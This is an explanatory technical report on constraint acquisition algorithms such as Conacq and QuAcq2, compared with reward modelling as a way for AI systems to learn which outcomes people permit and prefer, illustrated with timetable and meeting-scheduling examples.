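# Learning what humans want as constraint acquisition rather than reward inference

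## Learning what is permitted and learning what is preferred

Constraint acquisition is a family of methods for learning which combinations of choices a person will accept. A program collects examples that the person has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, sometimes generating the examples itself, and builds a list of rules that fits the labels. The methods come from constraint programming, a branch of computer science in which people state the rules of a problem, such as a factory schedule, and software searches for a solution. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, has mostly used reward inference instead. In reward inference, a program fits a numerical score to human judgements, and developers then train an AI system to score well.

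Constraint acquisition and reward inference represent what a person wants in different ways. Suppose a school secretary is drawing up a timetable. Constraint acquisition treats some timetables as acceptable and rules out others, such as one that puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Reward inference gives every timetable a score, and a higher score is better. What people want often combines the two. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, give the example of a car trip, where "drive to the grocery store" is the reward and following the driving rules is the constraint. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), an approach based on preferences, often called reward or utility, dominates the theory and practice of alignment research.

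### A set of permitted outcomes

Suppose the secretary has only three lessons to place, maths, French and sport, and four time slots in the day. One teacher takes both maths and French, and maths has to come before sport. The vocabulary of constraint acquisition then looks like this:

| Term | Meaning | In the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | One thing to decide | The slot for maths |
| Domain | The values open to a variable | Slots 1 to 4 |
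| Constraint | A rule saying which combinations of values are allowed for a particular group of variables | Maths and French never share a slot |
| Scope | The group of variables that one constraint is about | Maths and French |
| Constraint network | A set of constraints over the same variables | The rule about the shared teacher together with the rule about sport |
| Basis | The finite list of candidate constraints the learner can choose from | "No later than", "no earlier than" and "not at the same time as", for every pair of lessons |
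| Target network | The constraints that describe what the person actually accepts | The secretary's real rules, which nobody has written down |
| Membership query | A question showing one complete example and asking whether it is acceptable | "Maths 1, French 2, sport 3: would this do?" |
| Partial query | The same question about an example in which only some variables have values | "Maths 1, French 1, sport still open: all right so far?" |

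*Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2021) and the field's main overview, *Constraint Acquisition* (Bessière, Koriche and colleagues, 2017), give formal versions of these definitions. The overview uses the word "bias" for the basis.

A timetable is permitted if it violates none of the constraints. Three lessons in four slots make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 timetables. Maths can come before sport in six ways, and each of these leaves three slots for French, so the secretary's rules permit 18 of the 64. The learner starts with three candidate relations for each of the three pairs of lessons, which makes nine candidates. Any selection from the nine is a possible network, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible networks. "Maths before sport" is not one of the nine, but the learner can build it from two that are: maths no later than sport, and maths not at the same time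 as sport.

The basis stays manageable only if each rule involves only a few variables. With *n* variables and *t* relations that each join at most *k* of them, it has at most about *n*ᵏ × *t* entries. A single relation that could apply to any number of variables, such as "all of these differ", would add one candidate for every subset of the variables, or 2ⁿ candidates. The 2017 overview leaves out such relations for that reason.

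The standard set-up also assumes that the target network lies inside the basis. If the secretary always refuses French in the last slot, no combination of the nine candidate constraints can describe her wishes exactly, because each compares two lessons and her rule concerns only one.

Nor does the learner have to recover the secretary's own list of rules. If maths may be no later than French, and French no later than sport, then "maths no later than sport" adds nothing, and networks with and without it permit the same timetables. The learner has converged once every network that agrees with the answers so far permits exactly the same things. (The next section takes up the set of surviving networks, called the version space.)

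The correct answer to a partial query can be yes even when the fragment cannot be extended to a full solution. If maths is in slot 4, French is in slot 2 and sport is left open, the answer is yes because no rule about the two placed lessons is broken, even though no permitted slot remains for sport. Bessiere and colleagues chose this definition deliberately. If "yes" had to mean that the fragment extends to a full solution, the person would have to solve an NP-complete problem to answer, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every large case.

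### A score over outcomes

A reward model is a function, fitted to human judgements, that gives each behaviour a numerical score. People are poor at supplying such numbers directly. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still choose confidently between two responses. Developers therefore collect comparisons and need a formula that links comparisons to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

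P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that a rater picks A is about 0.73. With equal scores, it is 0.5. Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices probable, and the penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of its probability. Picking A adds 0.31 to the total penalty, while picking B adds 1.31 and pushes the two scores closer together. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, 102 and 101 also give 0.73.

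The Bradley-Terry model was originally a way to describe contests between players. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, call it common practice for language models but argue that it isn't necessary, because a reward model only has to rank options correctly for the training that follows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some of the model's well-known simplifications: it doesn't allow ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and it combines safety, helpfulness and accuracy into one number.

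Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they adjust a language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In best-of-N sampling, they leave the model unchanged, have it produce N answers to the same prompt, and return the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparisons but fits the language model to them without a separate reward model.

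### What each one leaves out

A permitted set does not rank its members. All 18 of the secretary's timetables count the same, even if she would much prefer one that ends early. She could add a rule against late finishes, but then the network would also exclude late timetables that she would accept on a day when nothing else fits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows this formally for linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "the agent eventually reaches the door". When neither the environment nor the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) involves chance, a formula in this logic only separates policies that satisfy it from those that do not, so it cannot put three policies in order.

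A score has the opposite gap, since it doesn't mark the line between acceptable and unacceptable options. If a program proposes five timetables that all double-book the same teacher, a reward model trained on comparisons will still rank them, and best-of-N sampling will return the top-ranked one. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that raising N from 1 to 32 more than doubled the number of cases in which the selected answer fell below a minimum standard.

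Their remedy is to let raters reject all the answers they see, an "outside option" that economists use in models of consumer choice. The score of an answer is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks it over rejecting everything. If raters would choose an answer over rejection three times in four, its score is log 3, or about 1.1. Acceptable answers score above zero and unacceptable ones below, and the position of this boundary can differ from prompt to prompt. Rho and Lee report that a version tuned for caution let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N in a test on the sentiment of film reviews. Although this test is narrow, the reasoning is general. The boundary was missing because nobody had asked the raters about it, and asking whether they would reject everything collects something close to the yes or no of a membership query.

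When a score is attached to finished outcomes, adding a boundary makes it the richer of the two representations, because it holds both a permitted set and a ranking. For example, a function on whole timetables can give 1 to each permitted timetable and 0 to the rest. This can fail for agents that collect reward step by step. Suppose a delivery robot may drive on the left or the right but must keep to the same side on both of two roads, and its reward depends only on the current road and the side it takes there. For left–left to beat left–right, the reward on the second road must be higher for left than for right. For right–right to beat right–left, the reward on that same road must be higher for right than for left. No reward of this form can satisfy both conditions, but a constraint network can express the requirement with a single rule that the two sides are equal.

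Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that such cases exist for Markov rewards, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which ignore how the agent reached its current state. Their example is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To test how common such cases are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. This limit applies to single-number rewards without memory, not to all rewards. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that a reward made of several numbers can capture every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies.

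So each representation captures something the other lacks, and a system that has to act well will usually need some of both. Experiments discussed later in this report compare how easy each is to learn correctly from people.

### Where constraint acquisition came from

Simonis (2026) dates the start of the field to the early 2000s in *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data*. The field's aim was practical, because constraint solvers were already good at timetables and factory schedules, but a specialist had to write the rules in a form a solver could use. In their 2017 overview, Bessière and colleagues describe the intended user as someone who has solved the problem by hand many times and can tell a good timetable from a bad one, but cannot turn that skill into a model. They therefore consider it unreasonable to show this user a finished constraint network and ask whether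 it is correct, since answering requires the modelling skill the user lacks.

In passive acquisition the person provides labelled examples, while in active acquisition the program picks the examples and asks the person about them. Either way, the learned rules should apply to new instances of the same problem. For example, a timetable model contains the rule that no teacher takes two classes at once, and the same model should work with next term's rooms and staff. Simonis complains that most of the existing research still learns a model for one instance of a problem, whereas a factory has different orders to schedule every day.

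The oracle, meaning whoever or whatever answers the questions, can be a person or a program. In one project it was a robot simulator that tried out sequences of movements and reported success or failure. Researchers can run a simulator as often as they like, but people tire, and Tsouros, Berden and Guns describe the large number of questions as a major limitation of current methods, especially for human users.

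Anyone who wants an AI system to stay within acceptable bounds faces a similar problem. People often recognise unacceptable conduct but cannot write out the full rule in advance, and they want the rule to hold in situations they have not yet judged. However, the secretary's problem comes with a fixed list of variables, a finite domain for each and a predefined basis. Nobody has these for the conduct of a general-purpose assistant.

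### How far the two literatures have met

No published work appears to apply constraint acquisition, under that name, to AI alignment, but several alignment researchers have independently arrived at similar ideas.

Work on side effects comes closest. In their 2018 conference paper *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot that has to turn off a switch across the room. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve moving a box or opening a door. The user has not mentioned any of these things. The robot sorts the features of its surroundings into free, locked and unknown, and treats the unknown ones as locked until the user permits a change. To avoid asking about everything, it first uses an algorithm to find the features that at least one best plan would alter. In the example these are the carpet, two boxes and a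 door. The robot need not ask about a third box and another door, because no best plan alters them.

In this report's terms, the basis holds one candidate constraint for each unknown feature, "leave this as it was", and each constraint applies until an answer removes it. A sequel, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), covers a robot that starts with no safe plan and looks for the shortest series of questions that either finds one or proves that none exists. In a small example with four unknown features, the best order takes 1.7 questions on average, while the obvious rule of asking first about the plan most likely to be safe takes 2.24.

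Singh (2017) presented *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects in Factored Markov Decision Processes* as alignment research, at a workshop called Aligned Artificial Intelligence. Its questions to the user differ from those in constraint acquisition. To answer "May I move this box?", the user has to understand the one rule it is about, whereas a membership query shows the user a whole outcome and the program has to find the rule.

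Recent work on language models reaches similar ideas from different starting points. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose learning constraints expressed in ordinary language. They argue that methods such as RLHF often fail to guarantee that constraints hold outside the training data. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats an intended objective as a large family of partial tests, each with its own threshold for acceptable loss, and uses learning theory to study how many of these tests a learner must see to do well on the others.

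*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) is the closest match in form to constraint acquisition. It models what a user wants as a hidden set of requirements drawn from a finite class of candidates, which is essentially a target network within a basis. The program proposes examples and uses the user's comments to narrow down the requirements. The paper's references range from bandit problems to language-model agents but include no paper on constraint acquisition.

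## Eliminating candidate constraints with labelled examples

A constraint acquisition program must find which candidates in its basis are rules that the person applies. If she accepts an example, the program deletes every candidate that the example violates, because none of them can be one of her rules. If she rejects an example, at least one of the candidates it violates must be one of her rules, but her answer does not show which one.

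An acceptance therefore usually gives the program more information than a rejection does. In a Sudoku experiment, Bessière and colleagues gave their program 6,480 candidate constraints. The program deleted half of them after seeing one correctly filled grid, but it did not confirm a single rule from 100 random grids, all wrong. A random grid breaks so many candidates at once that its rejection could be due to any of them.

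### Booking three meetings

Suppose a software assistant books meetings A, B and C into slots 1 to 4. The person it works for has two rules that the assistant does not know. A and B never share a slot, and B comes before C. The basis contains the relations "different" (≠), "earlier" (<) and "later" (>) for each pair of meetings. That makes nine candidates and 512 possible networks, as with the school timetable.

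An example such as (1,2,3) puts A in slot 1, B in slot 2 and C in slot 3. There are 64 such schedules, and the assistant learns the person's answer to four of them:

| Example (A, B, C) | Answer | Undecided candidates it violates | Effect | Networks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2,3) | Yes | A > B, A > C, B > C | Deletes all three | 64 |
| (2,1,2) | Yes | A < B, A ≠ C, A < C | Deletes all three | 8 |
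| (1,1,2) | No | A ≠ B | Confirms A ≠ B | 4 |
| (1,2,1) | No | B < C | Confirms B < C | 2 |

The person accepts a first schedule in which the meetings run in the order A, B, C, so none of the three "later" candidates can be a rule. They also accept a second schedule, in which A comes after B and shares a slot with C. This eliminates A < B and every remaining candidate about A and C, leaving only A ≠ B, B ≠ C and B < C.

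The third schedule violates five of the original nine candidates: A ≠ B, A < B, A > B, A > C and B > C. The two accepted schedules have already ruled out four of these, so A ≠ B must be the reason for the rejection. The fourth schedule also violates five candidates (A > B, A ≠ C, A < C, A > C and B < C), of which only B < C remains to explain its rejection.

Two networks now fit all four answers. One consists of A ≠ B and B < C, and the other adds B ≠ C. If B is earlier than C, the two cannot share a slot, so both networks permit the same 18 schedules. The assistant can therefore classify the 60 schedules it has not seen.

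Four answers are enough because, under this basis, whether a schedule is acceptable depends only on which of the nine candidates it violates. An answer about one schedule is therefore also evidence about the others. If the person could accept and reject schedules in any pattern, four answers would provide no evidence about the other 60.

Four is the smallest number of examples that would work. Every acceptable schedule puts A either before or after B, so it can delete only one of A < B and A > B, and deleting both takes two accepted schedules. Each of the two real rules also needs a rejected schedule that breaks only that rule. Otherwise the assistant could drop the rule and still explain every rejection. The schedule (1,1,1) breaks both rules, so its rejection would not confirm either of them.

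### Writing the answers as logic

Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues (2005), in *A SAT-Based Version Space Algorithm for Acquiring Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm called Conacq. It treats each candidate as a statement that is either true or false: "this is one of the person's rules". For an example *e*, let κ(*e*) be the set of candidates that *e* violates. Conacq then records each answer as follows:

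- If the answer is yes, it adds "not *c*" for every candidate *c* in κ(*e*).
- If the answer is no, it adds "*c*₁ or *c*₂ or …", listing every candidate in κ(*e*).

Logicians call each of these entries a clause. The rejection of (1,1,2) becomes the clause "A ≠ B or A < B or A > B or A > C or B > C". The acceptance of (2,1,2) adds the clause "not A < B", among others. This "not" means only that the person has no rule requiring A to come before B, so A may still do so.

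When Conacq deletes a candidate, it also removes it from every "or" clause, and a candidate left alone in its clause becomes a confirmed rule. The order of the answers therefore does not affect the result. If the rejection of (1,1,2) had come first, the assistant would have stored its clause with all five candidates. Accepting (1,2,3) would then have reduced the clause to "A ≠ B or A < B", and accepting (2,1,2) would have left A ≠ B.

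The networks that agree with every answer so far make up the version space, an idea that Conacq takes from earlier research on how programs learn categories from examples. The networks in the version space correspond one-to-one with the ways of making all the clauses true, so the clauses can represent the version space without listing its networks, which quickly become too numerous to list. The Sudoku basis of 6,480 candidates allows 2⁶⁴⁸⁰ networks, but the clauses need at most one entry per candidate per example.

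The clauses also let Conacq perform some useful operations with little computation. To find out whether the existing answers settle a new example, it adds a yes answer to one copy of the clauses and a no answer to another, then checks whether either copy produces a contradiction. If two people have each labelled examples, combining their clauses gives the networks that fit both sets of answers.

### Why acceptable examples cannot confirm a rule

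After its two acceptances, the assistant had three candidates left. Enforcing all three would have permitted exactly the right 18 schedules. But the assistant had no evidence that any of them was a real rule, because the empty network, which forbids nothing, also fitted both answers.

Even if the person had accepted all 18 permitted schedules, the same three candidates and eight networks would have remained. An acceptance can only delete candidate constraints, and the empty network contains none, so it is consistent with any number of acceptances. The assistant can establish that something is forbidden only if it sees at least one rejection or knows that the list of acceptable schedules is complete.

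The surviving networks range from the most specific to the most general. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a textbook chapter, describes this kind of learning as a search through hypotheses ordered in this way. In constraint acquisition, the most specific network contains every candidate that the program has not deleted. It is always unique and easy to compute. Acceptances loosen it by deleting candidates. Rejections exclude networks that permit too much. There can be a huge number of most general networks, because each unresolved "or" clause can explain the same rejection in several ways.

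Some systems nevertheless learn from acceptable examples alone. ModelSeeker, which Beldiceanu and Simonis built, looks for patterns in the rows, columns and similar groups of accepted solutions. It ranks the patterns, and the user picks the ones that are real rules. According to the 2017 overview by Bessière and colleagues, the system is fast partly because it does not try to prove convergence.

A pattern that every accepted example shares may come from how someone produced the examples. This happened with Simonis's more recent tool on a puzzle about arranging objects in equal-sized groups. The tool learned two extra rules about the order of rows and columns, which the puzzle does not require, because all the sample solutions happened to follow them. The tool also had rejected examples, but these could not remove the extra rules. A rejection never shows that a candidate is false, so the tool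 could at most drop candidates that explained none of the rejections.

### Convergence and redundant constraints

In the meeting example, B ≠ C stays undecided however many questions the assistant asks. The assistant could delete it only if the person accepted a schedule in which B and C share a slot, which she never does. It could confirm the constraint only if she rejected a schedule in which B and C share a slot and B is earlier than C, and no such schedule exists. A constraint that the others already imply is called redundant.

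In their 2005 paper, Bessiere and colleagues saw redundancy as an obstacle to convergence, because the program was left with several networks and could never narrow them down to one. The 2017 overview instead counts networks as the same if they permit the same examples, so a leftover candidate such as B ≠ C does not prevent convergence.

Recognising convergence can still be difficult, because a program has to show that no two surviving networks disagree on any example. A single disagreement is enough to show that the version space has not converged. Bessière and colleagues proved that recognising convergence is coNP-complete, so no known method is always quick.

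One of their examples shows how convergence can hide in the clauses. Suppose three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* must all be equal, and the candidates are ≤, ≠ and ≥ for each pair. After the person accepts (1,1,1) and rejects (2,2,3) and (1,2,2), the program has two clauses:

- *x* ≥ *z* or *y* ≥ *z*
- *x* ≥ *y* or *x* ≥ *z*

Neither clause has been reduced to a single candidate. But if *x* ≥ *z* were not a rule, *y* ≥ *z* and *x* ≥ *y* would both have to be rules, and together they imply *x* ≥ *z*. So every surviving network requires *x* ≥ *z*, whether or not it lists that rule. Four more rejections settle the whole problem in the same way, although every clause still contains two candidates.

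To make such deductions, the program needs background knowledge about how constraints combine, such as "if *x* ≥ *y* and *y* ≥ *z*, then *x* ≥ *z*". Bessière and colleagues tested the effect of this knowledge on ten small problems, with up to about 1,000 random examples each. The program proved convergence on five of the problems with background knowledge and on none without it.

The program often had the right network long before it could prove that the network was right. One test problem was to place four marks on a ruler so that no two pairs of marks were the same distance apart. The program confirmed four constraints from the first 526 examples and no more from the rest of the 1,000, but its most specific network already permitted exactly the right rulers.

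### Examples the person supplies and examples the program chooses

Those tests used Conacq.1, a passive version of Conacq whose results depend on what the examples cover. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (2025) identifies over-fitting as the main weakness of passive methods when examples are few or unrepresentative. A method over-fits when it learns accidental features of the examples as if they were rules.

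Conacq.2, which builds on *Query-driven Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, 2007), is an active learner that asks membership queries. A question is worth asking only if both answers are still possible. After the assistant's two acceptances, for example, asking about (1,2,4) would be pointless. The answer has to be yes, because (1,2,4) violates only candidates that the assistant has already deleted.

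Some useful questions guarantee more progress than others. At the same stage, the schedule (1,1,1) violates all three undecided candidates. A yes would delete them all and leave a single network, but a no would exclude only one of the eight networks. The 2007 paper calls such questions "optimistic". The schedule (1,1,2) violates just one undecided candidate, so either answer settles that candidate and halves the number of networks. In the 2017 overview's experiments, optimistic questions worked better when a large share of examples was acceptable, and halving questions worked better when acceptable examples were rare.

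The assistant cannot always find an example that halves the set of candidates. For example, any schedule that violates B ≠ C puts B and C in the same slot, which also violates B < C, so the assistant cannot test B ≠ C separately while both candidates are undecided.

Active learning also lets the program test whether it can stop. Once Conacq.2 has traced every rejection to a confirmed rule, it takes each undecided candidate and uses a constraint solver to search for an example that violates that candidate but obeys all the confirmed rules. If the solver finds one, that example becomes the next question. If it finds none for any candidate, the remaining candidates are all redundant and the program has converged. In the meeting example, the solver would find no schedule in which B is both earlier than C and in the same slot as C, so the program would stop.

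On the four-mark ruler, Conacq.2 proved convergence after 95 questions, while Conacq.1 had not done so after 1,000 random examples. But finding a good question is NP-hard. When it aimed for questions of the halving kind, Conacq.2 took between 0.05 and 11 seconds per question on average, depending on the problem. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2026) points out that people do not tolerate delays of several seconds between questions.

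A program may therefore stop before it has proved that all the networks that fit the answers are equivalent. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) calls this "premature convergence". The network the program returns fits every answer and may be correct, as on the four-mark ruler, but nobody can tell from the answers alone.

Delays and long question lists matter less when the oracle is a program. *A Query-Based Constraint Acquisition Approach for Enhanced Precision in Program Precondition Inference* (Menguy et al., 2025) describes PreCA, a tool that works out which inputs a piece of software can safely handle. PreCA chooses inputs, runs the software on them, and treats each outcome as the answer. Its results after five seconds matched or beat those of other methods after an hour. For one function in the standard C library, it found a more precise condition than the documentation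 gives.

### When no network fits

Suppose the person also refuses to hold meeting A in slot 4. After the four answers in the table, she rejects a fifth example, (4,1,2). This schedule violates A < B, A < C and B > C, but the assistant has already deleted all three because she accepted earlier examples that violated them. No remaining candidate explains the rejection, so the version space has collapsed, meaning that no network in the basis fits all five answers.

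A collapse means either that the basis lacks a rule the person applies or that one of the answers is wrong. Checking for a collapse is easy, unlike checking for convergence. The program takes the most specific network, which contains every candidate it has not deleted, and tests whether that network forbids each rejected example. If this network permits one of them, every looser network does too.

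However, a version space can remain non-empty even when the basis is inadequate. Simonis tested his tool on a chess puzzle in which pieces may also attack along repeated knight's moves, a rule the tool could not express. It still classified every test example correctly, because each unacceptable one also broke another rule. But most of the new solutions it generated were wrong.

An active learner can miss this problem. Conacq.2 queries an example only if at least one network would remain whichever answer it gets, so no answer can make its version space collapse. If it had converged after the four answers in the table, it would never have queried (4,1,2), because all the remaining networks permit that schedule.

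The damage would have been worse if the question had come earlier. Suppose the assistant asks about (4,1,2) straight after (1,2,3). The person says no because of slot 4, but the assistant can only conclude that A < B or A < C is a rule. Both candidates forbid (2,1,2), which the person would accept. The assistant therefore predicts a no to (2,1,2) and does not ask, although her yes would have exposed the mistake. A program that sometimes asked questions whose answers it could already predict might notice the mistake.

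## Finding the violated constraint with partial questions

When several rules could explain a rejection, Conacq stores the possible explanations until later examples distinguish between them. QuAcq, short for Quick Acquisition, immediately shows the person parts of the rejected example to find which variables caused the problem, then uses a few more questions to identify the rule that connects them.

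*Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries* (Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first version, QuAcq1. QuAcq1 could not learn two rules about the same variables, or a rule whose variables all appeared in another rule. *Learning constraints through partial queries* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2023) removed both limits in QuAcq2.

### One round of questions

QuAcq2 keeps a list of learned rules and a list of undecided candidates. The first list can start empty or contain rules that the person was already able to state. Each round has three steps:

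1. QuAcq2 generates an example that satisfies every learned rule but violates at least one undecided candidate, and asks whether it is acceptable.
2. If the answer is yes, it deletes every candidate that the example violates, as Conacq does.
3. If the answer is no, a procedure called FindScope finds the variables of one broken rule. A second procedure, FindC, then works out the rule and adds it to the learned list.

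*Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) explains that a no is as useful as a yes. Each example satisfies all the rules the program has learned, so a no means that the example breaks a rule still to be learned. Like Conacq.2, QuAcq2 stops when no example can satisfy the learned rules and break an undecided candidate, because the undecided candidates are then all redundant.

FindScope hides some of the values in the rejected example and shows the person the rest. If the person still objects, the visible values are enough to break a rule, so the search can ignore the hidden ones. If the person no longer objects, at least one hidden variable belongs to the rule. FindScope then splits the hidden variables in half and restores one of the halves. Once it finds one variable in the rule, it keeps that variable's value visible and searches for the others the same way. Because of the halving,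 the number of questions per rule grows only logarithmically with the number of variables.

This search works only if every larger example containing an unacceptable fragment is also unacceptable, a property mathematicians call monotonicity. FindScope borrows its method from QuickXplain, an algorithm that finds a smallest set of conflicting constraints, but uses the person's answers in place of QuickXplain's computationally demanding consistency checks. *Learning to Learn in Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) lets the program choose where to split, so the two parts can be unequal, and shows that the search remains complete as long as neither part is empty.

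FindScope only hides values, whereas FindC assigns new ones to the variables that FindScope has found. It picks values that some of the remaining explanations forbid and others allow, so each answer eliminates some explanations.

Partial examples also help with step 1. Late in the process, it can be very hard to find a complete example that satisfies all the learned rules but violates a candidate. On a Sudoku variant with 81 cells, the solver once needed ten minutes to generate one question, and QuAcq2 never finished within the limit of one hour per question. Bessiere and colleagues then gave the solver about one second and allowed it to leave cells empty. With this change, QuAcq2 finished on all ten runs. In one of them, most of the later questions covered only 35 to 45 cells. The 2025 system in *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* also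 draws on methods that generate questions about only the variables that still matter.

### Learning two rules from one rejection

Bessiere and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five variables, X1 to X5, whose values are whole numbers from −10 to 10. The basis contains 60 candidates: ≤, ≥ and ≠ for each pair of variables, and every constraint of the form "the sum of these two variables differs from that third one". The person's three rules are X1 = X5, X2 < X3 and X2 + X3 ≠ X4. The program has to build each of the first two from a pair of candidates.

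The first example, (0,1,2,3,4), breaks two of the rules because X1 and X5 differ and 1 + 2 = 3. In the table, a dot marks a hidden value.

| | Asked by | Example shown | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main loop | (0,1,2,3,4) | No | FindScope starts |
| 2 | FindScope | (0,1,2,·,·) | Yes | Deletes X1 ≥ X2, X1 ≥ X3, X2 ≥ X3 |
| 3 | FindScope | (0,1,2,3,·) | No | X4 is in the scope |
| 4 | FindScope | (0,1,·,3,·) | Yes | Deletes X1 ≥ X4, X2 ≥ X4; X3 is in the scope |
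| 5 | FindScope | (·,·,2,3,·) | Yes | Deletes X3 ≥ X4; X2 is in the scope |
| 6 | FindC | (·,2,3,1,·) | Yes | Deletes X2 + X4 ≠ X3, X2 ≤ X4, X3 ≤ X4 |
| 7 | FindC | (·,3,2,1,·) | No | FindScope starts again |
| 8 | FindScope | (·,3,2,·,·) | No | X2 and X3 break a rule by themselves |
| 9 | FindC | (·,1,1,·,·) | No | Learns X2 < X3 |
| 10 | FindC | (·,1,2,−1,·) | Yes | Deletes X3 + X4 ≠ X2; learns X2 + X3 ≠ X4 |

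Questions 2 to 5 locate the scope. The person accepts the first three values but objects when the program adds X4, so X4 belongs to the scope. The objection disappears when the program hides X3, so X3 belongs to it too. The person accepts X3 and X4 without the others, so X1 or X2 must also be involved. The program doesn't have to ask which one, because the only undecided candidate that the first four values now violate is X2 + X3 ≠ X4, which doesn't include X1.

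That candidate must therefore be a rule, but the person might also forbid other sums of the same three variables. FindC tests one of these sums with question 6, and the person accepts the example. Question 7 tests the other, X3 + X4 = X2, and the person refuses because the example also makes X2 larger than X3, which breaks a different rule. If the program had attributed the refusal to the sum, it would have learned a rule that the person does not have. To prevent this, QuAcq2 runs FindScope on every example that the person rejects during FindC. Question 8 shows that X2 and X3 are enough to cause the refusal, so the program works out their rule first.

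The values X2 = 3 and X3 = 2 violate X2 ≤ X3, and the person refused two equal values, which adds X2 ≠ X3. Together, these constraints mean X2 < X3. FindC can now return to the unfinished test with values that satisfy this constraint, and the person accepts them.

After ten answers, the program has decided 13 of the 60 candidates: three are parts of real rules and ten are eliminated. It has learned X2 < X3, although the first example satisfied that rule. The first example broke X1 = X5, but the program has not learned this rule yet because FindScope traces only one broken rule at a time. A later example will reveal it. For instance, if FindScope traces a refusal to X1 = 0 and X5 = 4, X1 ≥ X5 must be a rule. FindC can then ask about (1,1), which the person accepts, and (2,1), which they refuse. Only X1 = X5 fits all three answers.

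The MultiAcq algorithm instead looks for every rule that a rejected example breaks, but the number of questions it needs for each rule is proportional to the number of variables. A later algorithm, MQuAcq, also learns several rules from each rejected example while keeping the faster search.

### What the theorem guarantees

In a three-part proof, Bessiere and colleagues show that QuAcq2 always stops and that the network it returns permits exactly what the target network permits.

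First, the learned network never forbids anything the person accepts. FindC adds a rule only when all the remaining explanations for the refusals are equivalent, given the rules already learned, and at least one of them is part of what the person requires. Second, the learned network never permits anything the person rejects. A yes answer never deletes a real rule, and QuAcq2 continues until only redundant candidates are left, so it cannot miss one. Third, every round removes at least one candidate from a finite basis, so the process ends.

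This works even if the person never accepts a complete example. Someone might insist, without noticing the contradiction, that X1 = X2, X2 = X3 and X1 ≠ X3, which no complete example can satisfy. QuAcq2 still learns all three rules in five questions, because the person can say yes to the partial example (1,1,·), which rules out the candidate X1 ≠ X2. The person can then see the contradiction in the list of learned rules.

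The theorem assumes that the target network lies inside the basis, that every answer is correct, and that the person can judge a fragment on its own.

When the first assumption fails, QuAcq1 sometimes collapses, but QuAcq2 and Conacq.2 never do, so they give no warning. The second assumption was standard in 2023, when *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* noted that some passive methods could handle wrong answers but active ones could not. The third applies only to partial questions. Bessiere and colleagues introduced it in 2013 as an extra condition on what the user can do.

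A yes to a partial example means only that the values shown break no rule, but people who think ahead may say no because the example can't be completed. The algorithm can then learn a false rule. Suppose the meeting assistant, whose user wants B before C and never at the same time as A, runs QuAcq2. Its first question puts A in slot 3 and B in slot 4 and leaves C open. The correct answer is yes, but someone who notices that no slot is left for C after B might say no. QuAcq2 would conclude that the values of A and B break a rule, and the only candidate they violate is "A later than B". It would learn that rule at once and wrongly forbid four of the 18 acceptable schedules. From then on it would generate only examples that satisfy the false rule, so it would never discover the mistake.

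### Which parts of a behaviour can a person judge?

Research on safe reinforcement learning already collects judgements about parts of behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) define a trajectory, the sequence of situations an agent passes through and actions it takes, as safe only if every segment is safe. FindScope needs this property, that one unsafe segment makes the whole trajectory unsafe.

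Low and Kumar also stress that safety can depend on what happened earlier. For example, the delivery robot that has to stay on one side does nothing wrong until it has driven on both. A method that labels each moment separately cannot handle such rules, but partial questions can. The person accepts each half of the journey and rejects the combination, so FindScope returns both halves as part of the rule.

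The main difficulty is missing information that could turn a no into a yes. Suppose a software agent plans to copy a folder, check the copy and delete the original. If a question leaves out the check, the plan looks reckless. Strictly, the person should still answer yes, because the missing step might be a check. But many people would assume that nothing happens between copying and deleting, and say no.

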